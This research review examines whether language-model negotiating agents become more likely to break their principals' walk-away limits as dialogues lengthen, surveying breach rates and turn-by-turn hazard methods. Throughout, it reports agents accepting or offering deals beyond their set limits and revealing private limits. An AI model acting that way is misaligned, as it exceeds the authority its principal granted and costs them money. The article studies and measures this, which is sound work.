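# Erosion of walk-away limits over long multi-turn language-model negotiations

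## What a walk-away limit is and what it means for one to erode

A walk-away limit is the worst deal a party may accept in a negotiation, meaning the lowest price for a seller or the highest for a buyer. Economists call it a reservation price or reservation value. When someone (the principal) negotiates through an agent, the principal sets the limit as an instruction to the agent. The agent tries to get the best terms it can from the other side (the counterparty) without going past the limit.

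Some of these agents are now language models, programs that generate text in response to text. A principal usually gives such an agent its limit once, at the start, and the negotiation may then run for dozens of messages. The limit erodes if the agent becomes more likely to agree to terms that violate it as the conversation gets longer. Whether that happens, why it might, and whether repeating the limit helps are empirical questions. Answering them requires careful definitions, because several other things can look like erosion.

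### Where the number comes from

A sensible limit depends on what the principal will do if the talks fail. For example, an agent might be selling a used laptop online for an owner who already has a $420 offer from a repair shop across town. Getting to the shop would cost the owner $20 in time and fares, so walking away is worth $400. Any online sale below $400 would leave the owner worse off than selling to the shop, which negotiation textbooks call the owner's best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If the shop changes its offer, the limit should change too.

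Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, treat the reservation value as the value of the backup plan. Their worked example shows that a good fallback justifies bolder proposals as well as a higher floor. Bo has time to make Ace one dinner proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bo values fast food at 0.3 and expects Ace to agree to it with probability 0.9. Bo values sushi at 0.9 but expects Ace to agree with probability only 0.2. Without a fallback, Bo should propose fast food, which has an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. If Bo has a meal worth 0.2 in the freezer, a refusal yields 0.2 instead of nothing, so the expected value rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 for sushi and to 0.29 for fast food. Bo should now propose sushi, the riskier option, and can ignore any restaurant worth less than 0.2.

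Some limits have a different origin. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a budget meant to mirror an account balance or a spending cap. Exceeding such a budget may overdraw the account, which is a different sort of harm from a slightly poor bargain. With either kind of limit, the agent has no authority to go past the number.

### Payoffs, overlap and the no-deal case

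A party's gain from a deal is usually measured as the difference between the price and that party's limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses *s* for the seller's limit, *b* for the buyer's and *p* for the price. In a sale within both limits, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. If there is no deal, both get zero, even when walking away has value, because each limit already includes the value of the alternative. For the laptop owner, a sale at $450 is worth $50 more than walking away, and a sale at $380 is worth $20 less.

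Bergemann and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, which makes the limit a hard constraint. A deal beyond it has a payoff of minus infinity, so no run of good bargains elsewhere can make up for breaking it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the agent's reservation value as a hard constraint and leaves the rest of its bargaining behavior open. A tester will probably want to record both whether the limit was broken and by how much, since sales at $399 and at $300 both break a $400 limit, but the owner would care a good deal about the difference.

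The range of prices that both limits allow, from *s* up to *b*, is the zone of possible agreement. If the laptop's buyer could pay up to $460, the zone would run from $400 to $460, and a sale at $450 would give the seller $50 of the $60 in gains and the buyer $10. In the no-deal case, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so there is no such zone.

Suppose the laptop sale is one of these. The agent opens at $600 and has a limit of $400. The buyer bids $340 and can pay at most $380. Every price breaks at least one side's limit, and $390 breaks both, so the right outcome is no deal. But each side knows only its own limit, so the agent can't work out that the talks are hopeless. It has to keep refusing, or quit, based only on its own limit.

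No-deal cases make good tests because any agreement means that at least one agent broke its limit. When the zone of possible agreement is wide, an agent can bargain badly and settle at $405 without breaking its limit. Zhang and colleagues include a no-deal condition to test what they call exit discipline, and Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which 200 of the 600 product listings were no-deal cases.

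### How a language model holds a limit

A language model typically doesn't remember its limit between messages the way a human agent does. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the standard arrangement as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as independent unless the developer carries the history over. So at every turn, the model processes the system prompt (the instructions placed before the dialogue) and every message so far, then generates the next message.

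The limit is a line or two of text in that system prompt. Zhu and colleagues' prompt gave the buyer its budget and added, "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." Bergemann and colleagues used a longer prompt that explicitly prohibited loss-making deals and required a four-step check (identify, recall, calculate, decide).

An instruction not to sell below $400 is therefore the same at turn 25 as at turn 2, but the text around it grows. All of it sits in the context window, the text that a model can read when it writes its next turn, including the system prompt. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a window of a million tokens (fragments of words) for the company's recent models, and says that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises. Haggling over a laptop uses little of that window. Fifty messages of a hundred tokens each make 5,000 tokens, or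 half a percent of it. If an agent breaks its limit in a dialogue of that size, it can probably still read the limit when it does so.

Sometimes, though, the software leaves the limit out of the text the model receives. A developer using OpenAI's interface can put the limit in a separate instructions field, which applies only to the current request. If the software then continues the conversation by pointing to the previous response, the earlier instructions will not be in the context, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, so the software has to send them again. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. Others use compaction, which replaces early parts of a long conversation with a summary, and a limit stated in those parts survives only if the summary keeps it. These failures don't show how steadily the model follows an instruction it can see. Anyone testing an agent should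 save the exact text that reached the model at each turn and check that it includes the $400 limit.

Software can instead keep reminding the model of its limit. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets of buyers and sellers in which the prompt for every decision repeated the agent's reservation price and a rule against trading beyond it. The market did not enforce the rule, so agents could still post or accept loss-making prices. The simulations can therefore show how well a model keeps to a limit it has just read, but not whether it becomes less likely over time to keep to a limit stated only once.

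In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), software assembles the agent's prompt at each turn from the full history, the current offer and an instruction that depends partly on the turn number. From turn 31, if there is a current offer, the agent is told to accept anything above its reservation value. This is consistent with the limit, but it makes the effect of dialogue length harder to isolate, because the instruction changes as the dialogue gets longer.

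### What counts as a breach

A breach is a binding act, either an acceptance or a formal offer, on terms worse than the limit in force.

Accepting $380 for the laptop clearly breaches the limit. Formally offering to sell at $380 also breaches it, as soon as the agent makes the offer, because the buyer can then close the deal without asking again. The offer is still a breach if the buyer declines, since only luck prevented the sale.

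Mentioning a price doesn't breach the limit, because it doesn't commit the principal to anything. For example, an agent might write "similar machines go for about $380" or ask whether the buyer would be interested at $380 without the charger. Such remarks may still be poor bargaining or an early warning of a breach.

In free conversation, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, a price in a message could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Zhu and colleagues let their agents talk freely, so they needed another model, GPT-4o, to identify the latest proposed price in each round and judge whether the buyer had accepted. If GPT-4o misreads a message, a breach can be recorded where none occurred, or a real one missed. The Bergemann and Zhang teams avoid this problem by having agents make offers and acceptances as formal actions, separate from their messages. Where an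 agent negotiates only in free text, "Fine, $380 works" should count as an acceptance, since any buyer would take it as one.

Published counts don't all follow this definition. Bergemann and colleagues' violation rate covers only agreed prices, so it would omit an offer of $380 that the buyer declined. Zhang and colleagues' measure of critical violations combines broken reservation values with out-of-range prices and invalid actions, so it isn't a breach rate, though it may be a good measure of general compliance.

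### Four ways the laptop sale could go

The turn numbers here count only the agent's own turns, since those are the only points at which it can commit a breach.

Suppose first that the agent comes down from $600 to $450. This is an ordinary concession that the principal has allowed. Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's concession as a share of the room left above the limit, which here is (600 − 450) / (600 − 400) = 0.75. Giving up three quarters of the room in one move may be bad bargaining, but the price is still above the $400 limit. A move crosses the limit only when the share exceeds 1, as it would if the agent went from $450 to $380, where the share is (450 − 380) / (450 − 400) = 1.4.

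If the buyer instead moves quickly to $380 and the agent accepts at turn 2, the agent has breached its limit and cost the owner $20. This isn't evidence of erosion, because the dialogue has barely begun. The agent may have misread the number, or the model may generally tend to close deals, and it might do the same thing just as often at turn 25. A high overall breach rate is a fault in an agent, but it doesn't show whether breaches become more likely as the dialogue gets longer.

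Now suppose the agent refuses $380 at turn 5, but the buyer keeps repeating the offer and the agent accepts it at turn 25, with its limit unchanged. This illustrates erosion, which is a rise in the chance of a breach as the dialogue lengthens, with the temptation held equal. If the buyer had instead offered $340 at turn 5 and $395 at turn 25, the later offer would have been harder to refuse at any point in the conversation, so accepting it would not by itself show erosion.

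An agent with the same small chance of breaching its limit at every turn will sometimes keep to the limit at turn 5 and breach it at turn 25. A single transcript therefore can't establish erosion, and a test has to estimate the risk of a breach at each turn across many dialogues.

In the last version, the repair shop cuts its offer, the owner lowers the limit to $370, and the agent then sells at $380. This is not a breach, since the owner ends up $10 better off than by walking away, although the same price would have meant a $20 loss the day before. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, a study of long dialogues in general rather than negotiation, treat a standing constraint as binding only until the user updates or revokes it. The definition of a breach includes the phrase "in force" for the same reason.

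Only the principal can change the limit. A buyer's claim that "the owner told me $370 is fine" doesn't change it, however plausible it sounds. According to Anthropic, a developer using its recent models can insert a new system instruction partway through a conversation with the same authority as the original, so a genuine update doesn't have to look like a message from the buyer. A test that allows updates has to log each limit with the turn at which it took effect. Otherwise the scorer will judge the $380 sale against the old $400 limit.

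Updates also allow the opposite failure, in which the agent keeps applying the old limit. *StateWise* (2026), which also studies dialogue in general, describes a model trained to track constraints as they change. On conversations like those in its training, the model wrote out the current state exactly right at 92% of turns. Yet on held-out conversations it relapsed into withdrawn constraints at a rate of 0.246, against 0.130 before that training. Being able to state the current constraints did not ensure that the model followed them. An agent that relapsed after the cut to $370 would refuse $380, costing the owner $10 without committing a breach. If the principal had instead raised the limit to $430, the same error could lead the agent to sell at $410, which would be a breach.

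There are three competing explanations for why an agent that once refused $380 might later accept it. The first is that the agent drifts from its instructions. Zhu and Yuan describe models that can still recite a rule when asked but have stopped applying it. The second is the limit's position in the context. Earlier work that Zhu and Yuan cite found that information in the middle of a prompt was harder to use than information near either end. The third is that the agent may concede gradually, from $450 to $420 to $405 to $395, because it compares each price with the previous one instead of with its $400 limit.

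## What published breach rates say about dialogue length

Four studies, covering about 80,000 simulated negotiations in total, have measured how often language models agree to deals beyond their limits. Most of the newer models rarely did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate a short negotiation, but it is much weaker evidence about long ones, because three of the four studies appear to have stopped the talks after about ten rounds, and in one of them the agents saw their limit again every round.

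Zhu and colleagues ran the oldest of the four studies. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargained over 50 real products, including vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, at five budget levels, for a total of 20,250 negotiations if every pairing ran in full. Bergemann and colleagues held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, in which five models formed 25 buyer-seller pairings and each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings.

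In the other two studies, a program replaces the opposing model. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, the TERMS-Bench paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a program with fixed rules set the counterparty's prices and decide which offers it accepted, while a language model only put those decisions into words. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each played the same 1,800 episodes. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) act for consumers in disputes and sales. Each model played 1,435 scenarios from the SovereignNegotiation-Bench benchmark against a scripted counterparty, whose offers follow a fixed rule. In one scenario, Ethan owes a hospital $5,450. His agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 on its own, must ask him before agreeing to anything between that and $3,600, and must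 never agree to more.

| Study | Cap on length | When the agent sees its limit | Counterparty | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 30 rounds | In the system prompt | Another language model | Over-budget deals by buyers: 0.36% to 11.76%. Below-cost deals by sellers: 0.31% to 7.91% |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 10 rounds | In the system prompt, with an instruction to recall it before deciding | Another language model | Under 1% where a deal was possible. In no-deal cases: 0% to 0.4% for buyers, 0% to 2.3% for sellers |
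| Zhang and colleagues | Apparently 10 rounds | Every round | Program with fixed rules | Critical violations, which include other errors: 0% to 2.06% of episodes |
| Liu | 10 agent turns | In the system prompt | Program with fixed rules | Deals beyond the limit: 1% to 26% of episodes |

### What the caps and rates count

The caps are hard to compare because papers count rounds differently. A round usually means one turn by each party, but Bergemann and colleagues number each party's move separately in their sample transcripts, so the seller acts in rounds 1, 3 and 5. If their cap of ten works the same way, an agent gets only about five turns. Where a deal was possible, the average negotiation ended after six or seven of these rounds, which would give each side about three turns, barely enough for a walk-away limit to erode.

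The breach rates also measure different things. TERMS-Bench counts critical violations, a broader category than broken limits, and seven of the 13 models had none. GLM-5.1 had them in 24 of its 1,800 episodes (1.33%), but it closed no deals in the 600 episodes where no deal could satisfy both sides' limits. Zhang and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 broke its reservation value in these no-deal episodes. Those breaches were presumably formal offers that the counterparty rejected, so a count based on agreed prices would have shown no breaches by GLM-5.1. Only Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal in a no-deal episode, and it did so once.

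An agent that never breaks its limit in one task may still do so in a slightly different one. GPT-4o-mini had no critical violations in the main test, but it lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed in a commercial version, where profit also depends on lot size, fulfillment costs and overhead. Zhang and colleagues describe these as deals below the agent's reservation price. Some of the losses may come from the accounting, since two simple rule-based agents that never broke a limit in the main test also lost money on 2.1% of their deals in the commercial version. But GPT-4o-mini's rate is high enough above theirs that a tester shouldn't assume an agent that respects a limit given as one number will also respect one it has to work out.

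Breach rates also depend on whether they are calculated per episode or per deal. In Liu's results, the median model agreed to deals beyond its limit in 3% of episodes, and 15 of the 17 models did so in 6% or fewer. The worst, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did so in 26% of episodes, but it reached an agreement in only 35%, so about three quarters of its deals were beyond the limit. An agent that rarely closes a deal can therefore have a low breach rate per episode even if most of the deals it closes are beyond its limit.

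An average breach rate can also include many cases in which the buyer has no real reason to exceed its budget. Every buyer that Zhu and colleagues tested kept to its budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so all the over-budget deals came from the three tighter budget levels. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest overall rate, at 11.76%. If the five levels count equally, its rate at those three is nearly 20%.

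### How much the rate depends on the counterparty

In the tournament, no model broke its own limit in more than 0.7% of the cases where a deal was possible, whether buying or selling. Where no deal was possible, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of cases, while sellers' rates ranged from 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

These averages cover five sellers, each facing five buyers, but 50 of the 55 breaches came against one buyer, o3. Each pairing had 200 no-deal cases. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of them, or 23 cases, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5%, or 19 cases. GPT-4.1's average of 2.3% over all 1,000 of its no-deal cases as a seller is also 23 breaches, so it never broke its limit against any other buyer. By the same calculation, all of Gemini-2.5-Flash's breaches and all seven of Gemini-2.5-Pro's came against o3.

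The published averages give little support to the idea that o3 got these deals by dragging the talks out. Negotiations lasted an average of 6.5 rounds with o3 as the buyer and 7.07 rounds with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the buyer, yet no seller broke its limit against Gemini-2.5-Pro in a no-deal case. These averages come from cases where a deal was possible, though, so the no-deal talks may have gone differently.

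Bergemann and colleagues suggest that o3's aggressive opening offers put weaker opponents under pressure. This explanation fits o3 better as a seller than as a buyer. When selling, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. When buying, its first bid averaged 39% below the asking price, close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 40%. o3 did concede the least of the five models as a buyer, but only by a small margin. Something in how o3 bargained clearly worked on GPT-4.1, but these averages don't show what it was.

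Liu varied the counterparty's behavior under tighter control, using seven versions of every situation, one with a cooperative counterparty and six with different tactics. In the lowball version, the counterparty starts from a worse offer and concedes slowly. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of episodes with a breach of duty by 6 percentage points over the cooperative version. In the false-urgency version, the counterparty claims that its offer is about to expire but makes the same concessions as the cooperative one. The breach rate rose by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

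Liu's breach figures for these tactics aren't enough to conclude that worse offers erode limits and urgent talk doesn't, because they also count other failures, such as revealing private information or skipping a required approval. For example, if Ethan's agent agreed to pay $3,000 without asking him, it would exceed its authority but stay within the $3,600 limit. Slow concessions also probably make negotiations longer, and the design doesn't show whether the lowball effect comes from the worse offers or the extra turns.

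The way this counterparty responds to a revealed limit may also hold the breach rates down. If an agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and won't improve on it. Accepting that offer is a poor bargain but not a breach. Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B revealed its limit in 80% of episodes and made deals beyond it in only 3%. That 3% isn't evidence of firmness, because the model so often revealed the limit to a counterparty that would then offer exactly that amount.

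### The same models in different studies

A few models appear in more than one study, which allows a rough comparison between set-ups. In the earlier tests by Zhu and colleagues, the over-budget rate for buyers was 2.73% for o3 and 2.18% for GPT-4.1. In the tournament, o3 broke its limit as a buyer in 0.05% of cases where a deal was possible and 0.1% of cases where none was. GPT-4.1's rate as a buyer there was no more than 0.25%.

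Erosion would produce this pattern, since the earlier study allowed 30 rounds and the tournament allowed ten, but at least two other differences could explain it. First, the tournament's prompt was much more detailed about the limit. Second, the earlier study relied on GPT-4o to spot acceptances. If GPT-4o wrongly recorded an over-budget acceptance in one conversation out of 50, that alone would produce a breach rate of 2%.

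The pattern also does not hold for sellers. GPT-4.1 sold below cost at a rate of 0.71% in the study with the 30-round cap and in 2.3% of the tournament's no-deal cases, where its opponent was o3.

Gemma-4-31B was tested on two benchmarks that appear to differ in how often the agent sees its limit. In TERMS-Bench, the agent receives its reservation price each round, along with the counterparty's current offer and the number of rounds left. Gemma-4-31B had a critical violation in 0.06% of episodes (one in 1,800). In Liu's benchmark, where the limit is in the system prompt and the published prompts don't repeat it, the same model made deals beyond its limit in about 1% of episodes. The TERMS-Bench measure is broader, so the real gap may be wider.

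Repeating the limit may explain the difference, but the studies also differ in their counterparties, tasks and reasoning settings. Zhang and colleagues set models to their highest reasoning effort where they could, while Liu switched extended reasoning off for models that offer the choice. The comparison is a reason to run an experiment that keeps the model and the offers the same and changes only how often the agent sees its limit.

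The tournament falls between these two arrangements. Agents write private reasoning before they act, and an agent that follows the prompt's recall step restates its limit there. Bergemann and colleagues report that the software also adds an update of about 500 tokens at each turn, but they don't show whether these updates contain the limit. A low breach rate under these conditions shows that models can keep to a limit when they are regularly reminded of it, but not that they can do so through a long negotiation after reading it only once.

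### When in the dialogue agents broke their limits

Erosion is a claim about when breaches happen, which these studies cover least. The tournament results don't break down breaches by round, and Liu's don't break them down by turn. The main rates from the other two studies are also totals for whole negotiations.

A high breach rate can come entirely from the opening moves. Liu included a simple rule-based agent that accepts the first offer it receives, and it broke the limit in 99% of scenarios. The counterparty's opening offer is therefore almost always beyond the limit, so a model can breach on its first turn. Such early acceptances, rather than erosion, may account for most of Qwen3.5-0.8B's 26% rate.

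Dialogues that reach the 30-round cap offer the best chance of seeing late breaches. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers kept haggling until the cap even after the seller had named a firm bottom price. The researchers count these dialogues as rejections, but the buyer's limit might have failed if the dialogue had continued. Weaker buyers with low budgets were especially prone to haggling until the cap, Qwen2.5-7B most of all. That model also had the highest over-budget rate, but this doesn't show that long dialogues eroded its limit. Its breaches could just as well have come in the first few rounds, and the deadlocks could be the dialogues in which it held out.

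Comparing breach rates in long and short dialogues wouldn't show whether length erodes limits, because the limit itself affects how long a negotiation lasts. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it came within budget, whereas buyers with tight budgets bargained harder. Longer dialogues are therefore likely to involve more buyers with tight budgets, and a breach is more likely at any round when the budget is tight. Even o4-mini, as a seller, sometimes sold below cost to buyers with the lowest budgets, though it kept to its cost floor at every other budget level.

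A scripted counterparty solves part of this problem, since every agent faces the same rule. But in both scripted benchmarks, the counterparty's offers improve over time. Suppose the buyer of the laptop from the previous section can pay at most $380, opens at $300 and closes a quarter of the remaining gap each round. The first four bids are $300, $320, $335 and about $346. If the owner's limit is $400, accepting the first bid would cost the owner $100, and accepting the fourth about $54. The number of breaches per round could therefore rise without any erosion.

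Zhang and colleagues do measure, in each round, how well the agent estimates the counterparty's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. For every frontier model, the combined error in these estimates stayed flat or grew over ten rounds. These errors don't imply breaches, because an agent can misjudge a buyer completely and still refuse to sell below $400. But they suggest that more dialogue doesn't automatically make an agent better informed, and the study shows that a benchmark of this kind can track performance by round.

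### What short tests leave open

Twelve of the 13 models tested on TERMS-Bench closed no deals in its 600 no-deal episodes. By the usual rule of thumb for an event that never occurred (three divided by the number of trials), each model's true rate could still be as high as 0.5% per episode at 95% confidence. At that rate, if every episode lasts ten rounds and the risk is the same in each round, a 100-round negotiation would have about a 5% chance of ending in such a deal. This figure assumes no erosion, which would raise it by an amount that a ten-round test can't measure.

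The texts were also short. Bergemann and colleagues estimate that a negotiation in their system starts with about 2,500 tokens and adds about 1,100 per round, for a total of about 13,500 after ten rounds. Current models can read far more, and a principal who delegates a supply contract or a house purchase might well use more. None of the four studies shows how a model treats a limit stated 100,000 tokens earlier.

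*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* allows negotiations to run past 30 turns, but at that point its prompt starts telling agents to accept any offer above their reservation value. A breach after that would be hard to interpret as an effect of dialogue length, because the new instruction both pushes the agent to settle and reminds it of its limit.

The strongest models of late 2026 are also missing. Liu tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, and the other three studies are older. Newer models may well do better, as the many zero breach rates in TERMS-Bench suggest. But those rates come from agents that saw their limit every round, so they don't show how the same models would handle a limit stated once.

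Some of this wouldn't require new negotiations. Zhu and colleagues have published their code and data, and Liu plans to release all the episode logs. With complete transcripts, anyone could find the turn of each breach, check the current offer, and count how many dialogues were still running at that point.

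## Measuring breach risk turn by turn

The per-turn breach risk, *h*(*t*), is the number of dialogues with a first breach at turn *t* divided by the number that reached that turn without a breach. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. Erosion means that *h*(*t*) rises as *t* grows while the temptation stays the same.

Here is an invented test that begins with 1,000 dialogues and counts only the agent's own turns.

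| Turn | Dialogues still running | First breaches | Valid deals and walk-aways | Risk at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| 2 | 900 | 9 | 191 | 1% |
| 3 | 700 | 14 | 186 | 2% |
| 4 | 500 | 10 | 90 | 2% |

Turns 1 and 4 each have ten breaches, but only half as many dialogues remain in the table at turn 4, so the risk there is twice as high. The table excludes a dialogue after its first breach, even if the buyer declined the offer and the talks continued.

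### Allowing for deals and walk-aways

The survival curve *S*(*t*) combines these risks into the chance of getting through turn *t* without a breach:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

In the table, 43 of the 1,000 dialogues (4.3%) had a breach by turn 4. The formula, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives *S*(4) = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941, which suggests that 5.9% did. The estimate is higher because the formula treats a dialogue that has ended as if it could have continued at the same risk as the others.

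That assumption is harmless when the software stops every dialogue at a fixed cap. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which applies the same formula to safety failures in conversations of up to ten turns, treats those still safe at the cap as censored, meaning that they were safe through turn 10 and their later outcome is unknown. But a valid deal rules out a later breach, because once the laptop has sold for $450, the agent can't sell it for $380. Dialogues that end in a valid deal also tend to be ones where the buyer could afford a good price, so they probably never carried much risk of a breach.

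Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a better way to count. Bouke's subject is agents that exceed their authority in general, and the framework has three competing endings: approved completion, a safe stop and an escape from the agent's permitted scope. In a negotiation these correspond to a valid deal, a walk-away and a breach. If *R*(*k*) is the share of all dialogues still running at turn *k*, the share that have breached by turn *t* is

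*F*(*t*) = *h*(1)*R*(1) + *h*(2)*R*(2) + … + *h*(*t*)*R*(*t*)

For the table, this gives 0.010 + 0.009 + 0.014 + 0.010 = 0.043, which matches the actual count. The principal cares most about *F*, the chance that a delegated negotiation goes wrong, but testing for erosion requires *h*.

Both require a log that records how each dialogue ended. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 grouped agents that ran out of budget with agents that failed. A negotiation log should distinguish dialogues that hit the cap from those in which the agent walked away, particularly in a no-deal case, where walking away is the right result. The cap also has to be fixed in advance. If someone stops dialogues because they seem to be going badly, the remaining ones will make the agent look safer than it is.

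### A higher total doesn't mean a higher risk

If an agent has a constant 1% risk of a breach at every turn and nothing else ends the talks, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% after 10 turns and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% after 50. The cumulative risk is about four times as high after 50 turns, even though the agent is as reliable at turn 50 as at turn 1. A principal might reasonably refuse to delegate a 50-turn negotiation to this agent, but reminding it of its limit at turn 30 would not correct a decline, because its reliability hasn't declined.

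The total breach rate also depends on how quickly dialogues end for other reasons. If each turn has a 9% chance of ending in a valid deal or a walk-away, as well as a 1% chance of a breach, only about 10% of dialogues will have a breach, however high the turn cap is. Two tests of the same agent could therefore produce breach rates of 10% and 39.5% because one used a more stubborn buyer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks because they face a constant risk of failure throughout the task. Under a constant risk, the share of runs without a failure halves over a fixed period, the half-life. At a 1% risk per turn, the half-life is 69 turns.

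A survival curve can therefore fall steeply without any erosion. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a study of instruction following rather than negotiation, plots such curves for dialogues of up to 50 turns and finds that half of the best models' sessions have ended by around turn 15. A constant risk of 4.5% per turn would produce the same result. The curves aren't smooth, though. The common drops are steepest at turns 4–5 and 11–12, and the paper attributes them to the growing number of topics and instructions that the model has to track. If that is right, the task was getting harder, and the drops don't show that the model became worse at following the same instruction.

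### A survival analysis of 84,540 runs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, ICLR 2026) is the best model for the statistical side of a breach study. The researchers gave eight language models a version of the marshmallow test of children's patience. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. Agents that waited through all 20 steps got two. The researchers counted the first claim as the failure and treated runs that reached the end as censored.

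Their data have one row for every step of every run, up to the claim or the end. The row contains a 1 if the agent claimed at that step and a 0 if it waited. The 70,000 or so runs that lasted the distance supply 20 rows each, or more than 1.4 million in total. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the rows:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*(*t*) + *β* · *x*

Here *x* describes the run (the model, the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did), and *β* measures how much each factor raises or lowers the risk. Telling an agent that it was a child multiplied the odds of a claim by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. Being alone rather than in company made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of 0.99. The term *α*(*t*) is a separate baseline for each step. In a negotiation study, *x* would include the current offer and the time left. The main result would be *α*(*t*),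 because if limits erode, it should keep rising even after controlling for the offers and the deadline.

Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. (The paper's figure of 17.6% seems to be an average over the experimental conditions.) About 6% of runs ended at the first step, so more than a third of the failures happened before any dialogue could have eroded a limit. After that the risk was low on average, but the models differed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku had a low, nearly flat risk throughout. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had an early peak and a second rise over steps 14 to 19, and this late rise is the only pattern here that looks like erosion.

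The paper's regression would miss erosion in a particular agent because all eight language models share one baseline *α*(*t*), which each model can only shift up or down. A tester who wants to find such erosion should fit a separate baseline for each agent.

There are two other reasons not to apply the results to walk-away limits. The rules allowed an agent to eat its marshmallow at any time, so eating it early broke no instruction. Each prompt also included the minute count, so the late rise could be a response to the clock rather than to a longer dialogue. That response would be odd, because waiting should become easier as the second marshmallow gets closer, but the design can't separate the two explanations.

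### When the average falls and no agent has changed

As a test goes on, the dialogues still running become less representative of all those that started. In a study by Bogdanov and colleagues, some agents could see what share of their peers had already claimed. That share can only rise for a fixed group of agents, but the average share seen by agents still waiting sometimes fell, because agents who had seen many claims were more likely to claim and leave.

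The same process affects breach risk. Suppose half the agents in a test have a 5% risk at every turn and the other half have no risk. The average risk at the first turn is 2.5%. After 20 turns, 36% of the risky agents are still running without a breach. They make up 26% of the remaining agents, so the average risk has fallen to about 1.3%. Each agent's risk has stayed the same, but the falling average can make the agents appear to have grown more careful with experience.

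This can also hide real erosion. If the risky agents' breach risk rises steadily from 5% at turn 1 to 10% at turn 21, only 22% of them survive the first 20 turns. The average risk across all remaining agents then falls from 2.5% at turn 1 to about 1.8% at turn 21, even though the risk for each risky agent has doubled.

"Agents" here can mean different models or one model in different negotiations. A model might be prone to breaching its limit when it sells cars but never do so when it sells laptops, and the laptop dialogues would then make up most of the later turns.

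A version of this mistake has already occurred in research on AI agents. In 2026 Ord revised the constant-risk idea and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the data can't show this. Unless they are unusually steep, the standard curves of success against task length could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk, or even from tasks in which the risk rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because each task has only one length. Zhao proposes running each task at two lengths and comparing the two results for each task.

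### What else changes as a negotiation gets longer

Besides mixed populations, negotiations have several other confounds, which are factors that change along with dialogue length and can produce or hide the same pattern.

Long negotiations are often the ones with little room for a deal, as with the tight-budget buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study, so the risk of a breach can seem to rise with length even when limits don't erode. Differences between models can have the opposite effect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models bargained over supply contracts. The flagship models took more rounds on average than the weakest group (3.25 against 2.75) but accepted no loss-making contracts, while the weakest group did so in 19.2% of negotiations. Pooling those dialogues might make longer talks appear to protect against bad deals. Testers can avoid these problems by fixing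 both sides' limits, analyzing each model separately and deciding themselves when the critical offer arrives, rather than leaving the timing to the course of the bargaining.

A counterparty that can leave creates a further selection problem. Zhang and colleagues' scripted counterparty, for example, may walk out when the agent's price is beyond its own limit, which would tend to remove the firmest agents' dialogues first. A test of the effect of negotiation length should use a counterparty that never leaves.

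Bids that improve over time can also produce more late breaches without any erosion, as in the earlier laptop example. Presenting the same offer at every tested turn avoids this problem.

Deadlines are harder to deal with because a later turn is normally also closer to the end, which can itself make agents more likely to accept an offer. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes of simulated speaking time. The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when each message also included the time remaining. Offers were worth about the same in both conditions, and dialogues had about seven messages, but the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were more than six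 times higher with the countdown. With a limit on turns instead of time, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal.

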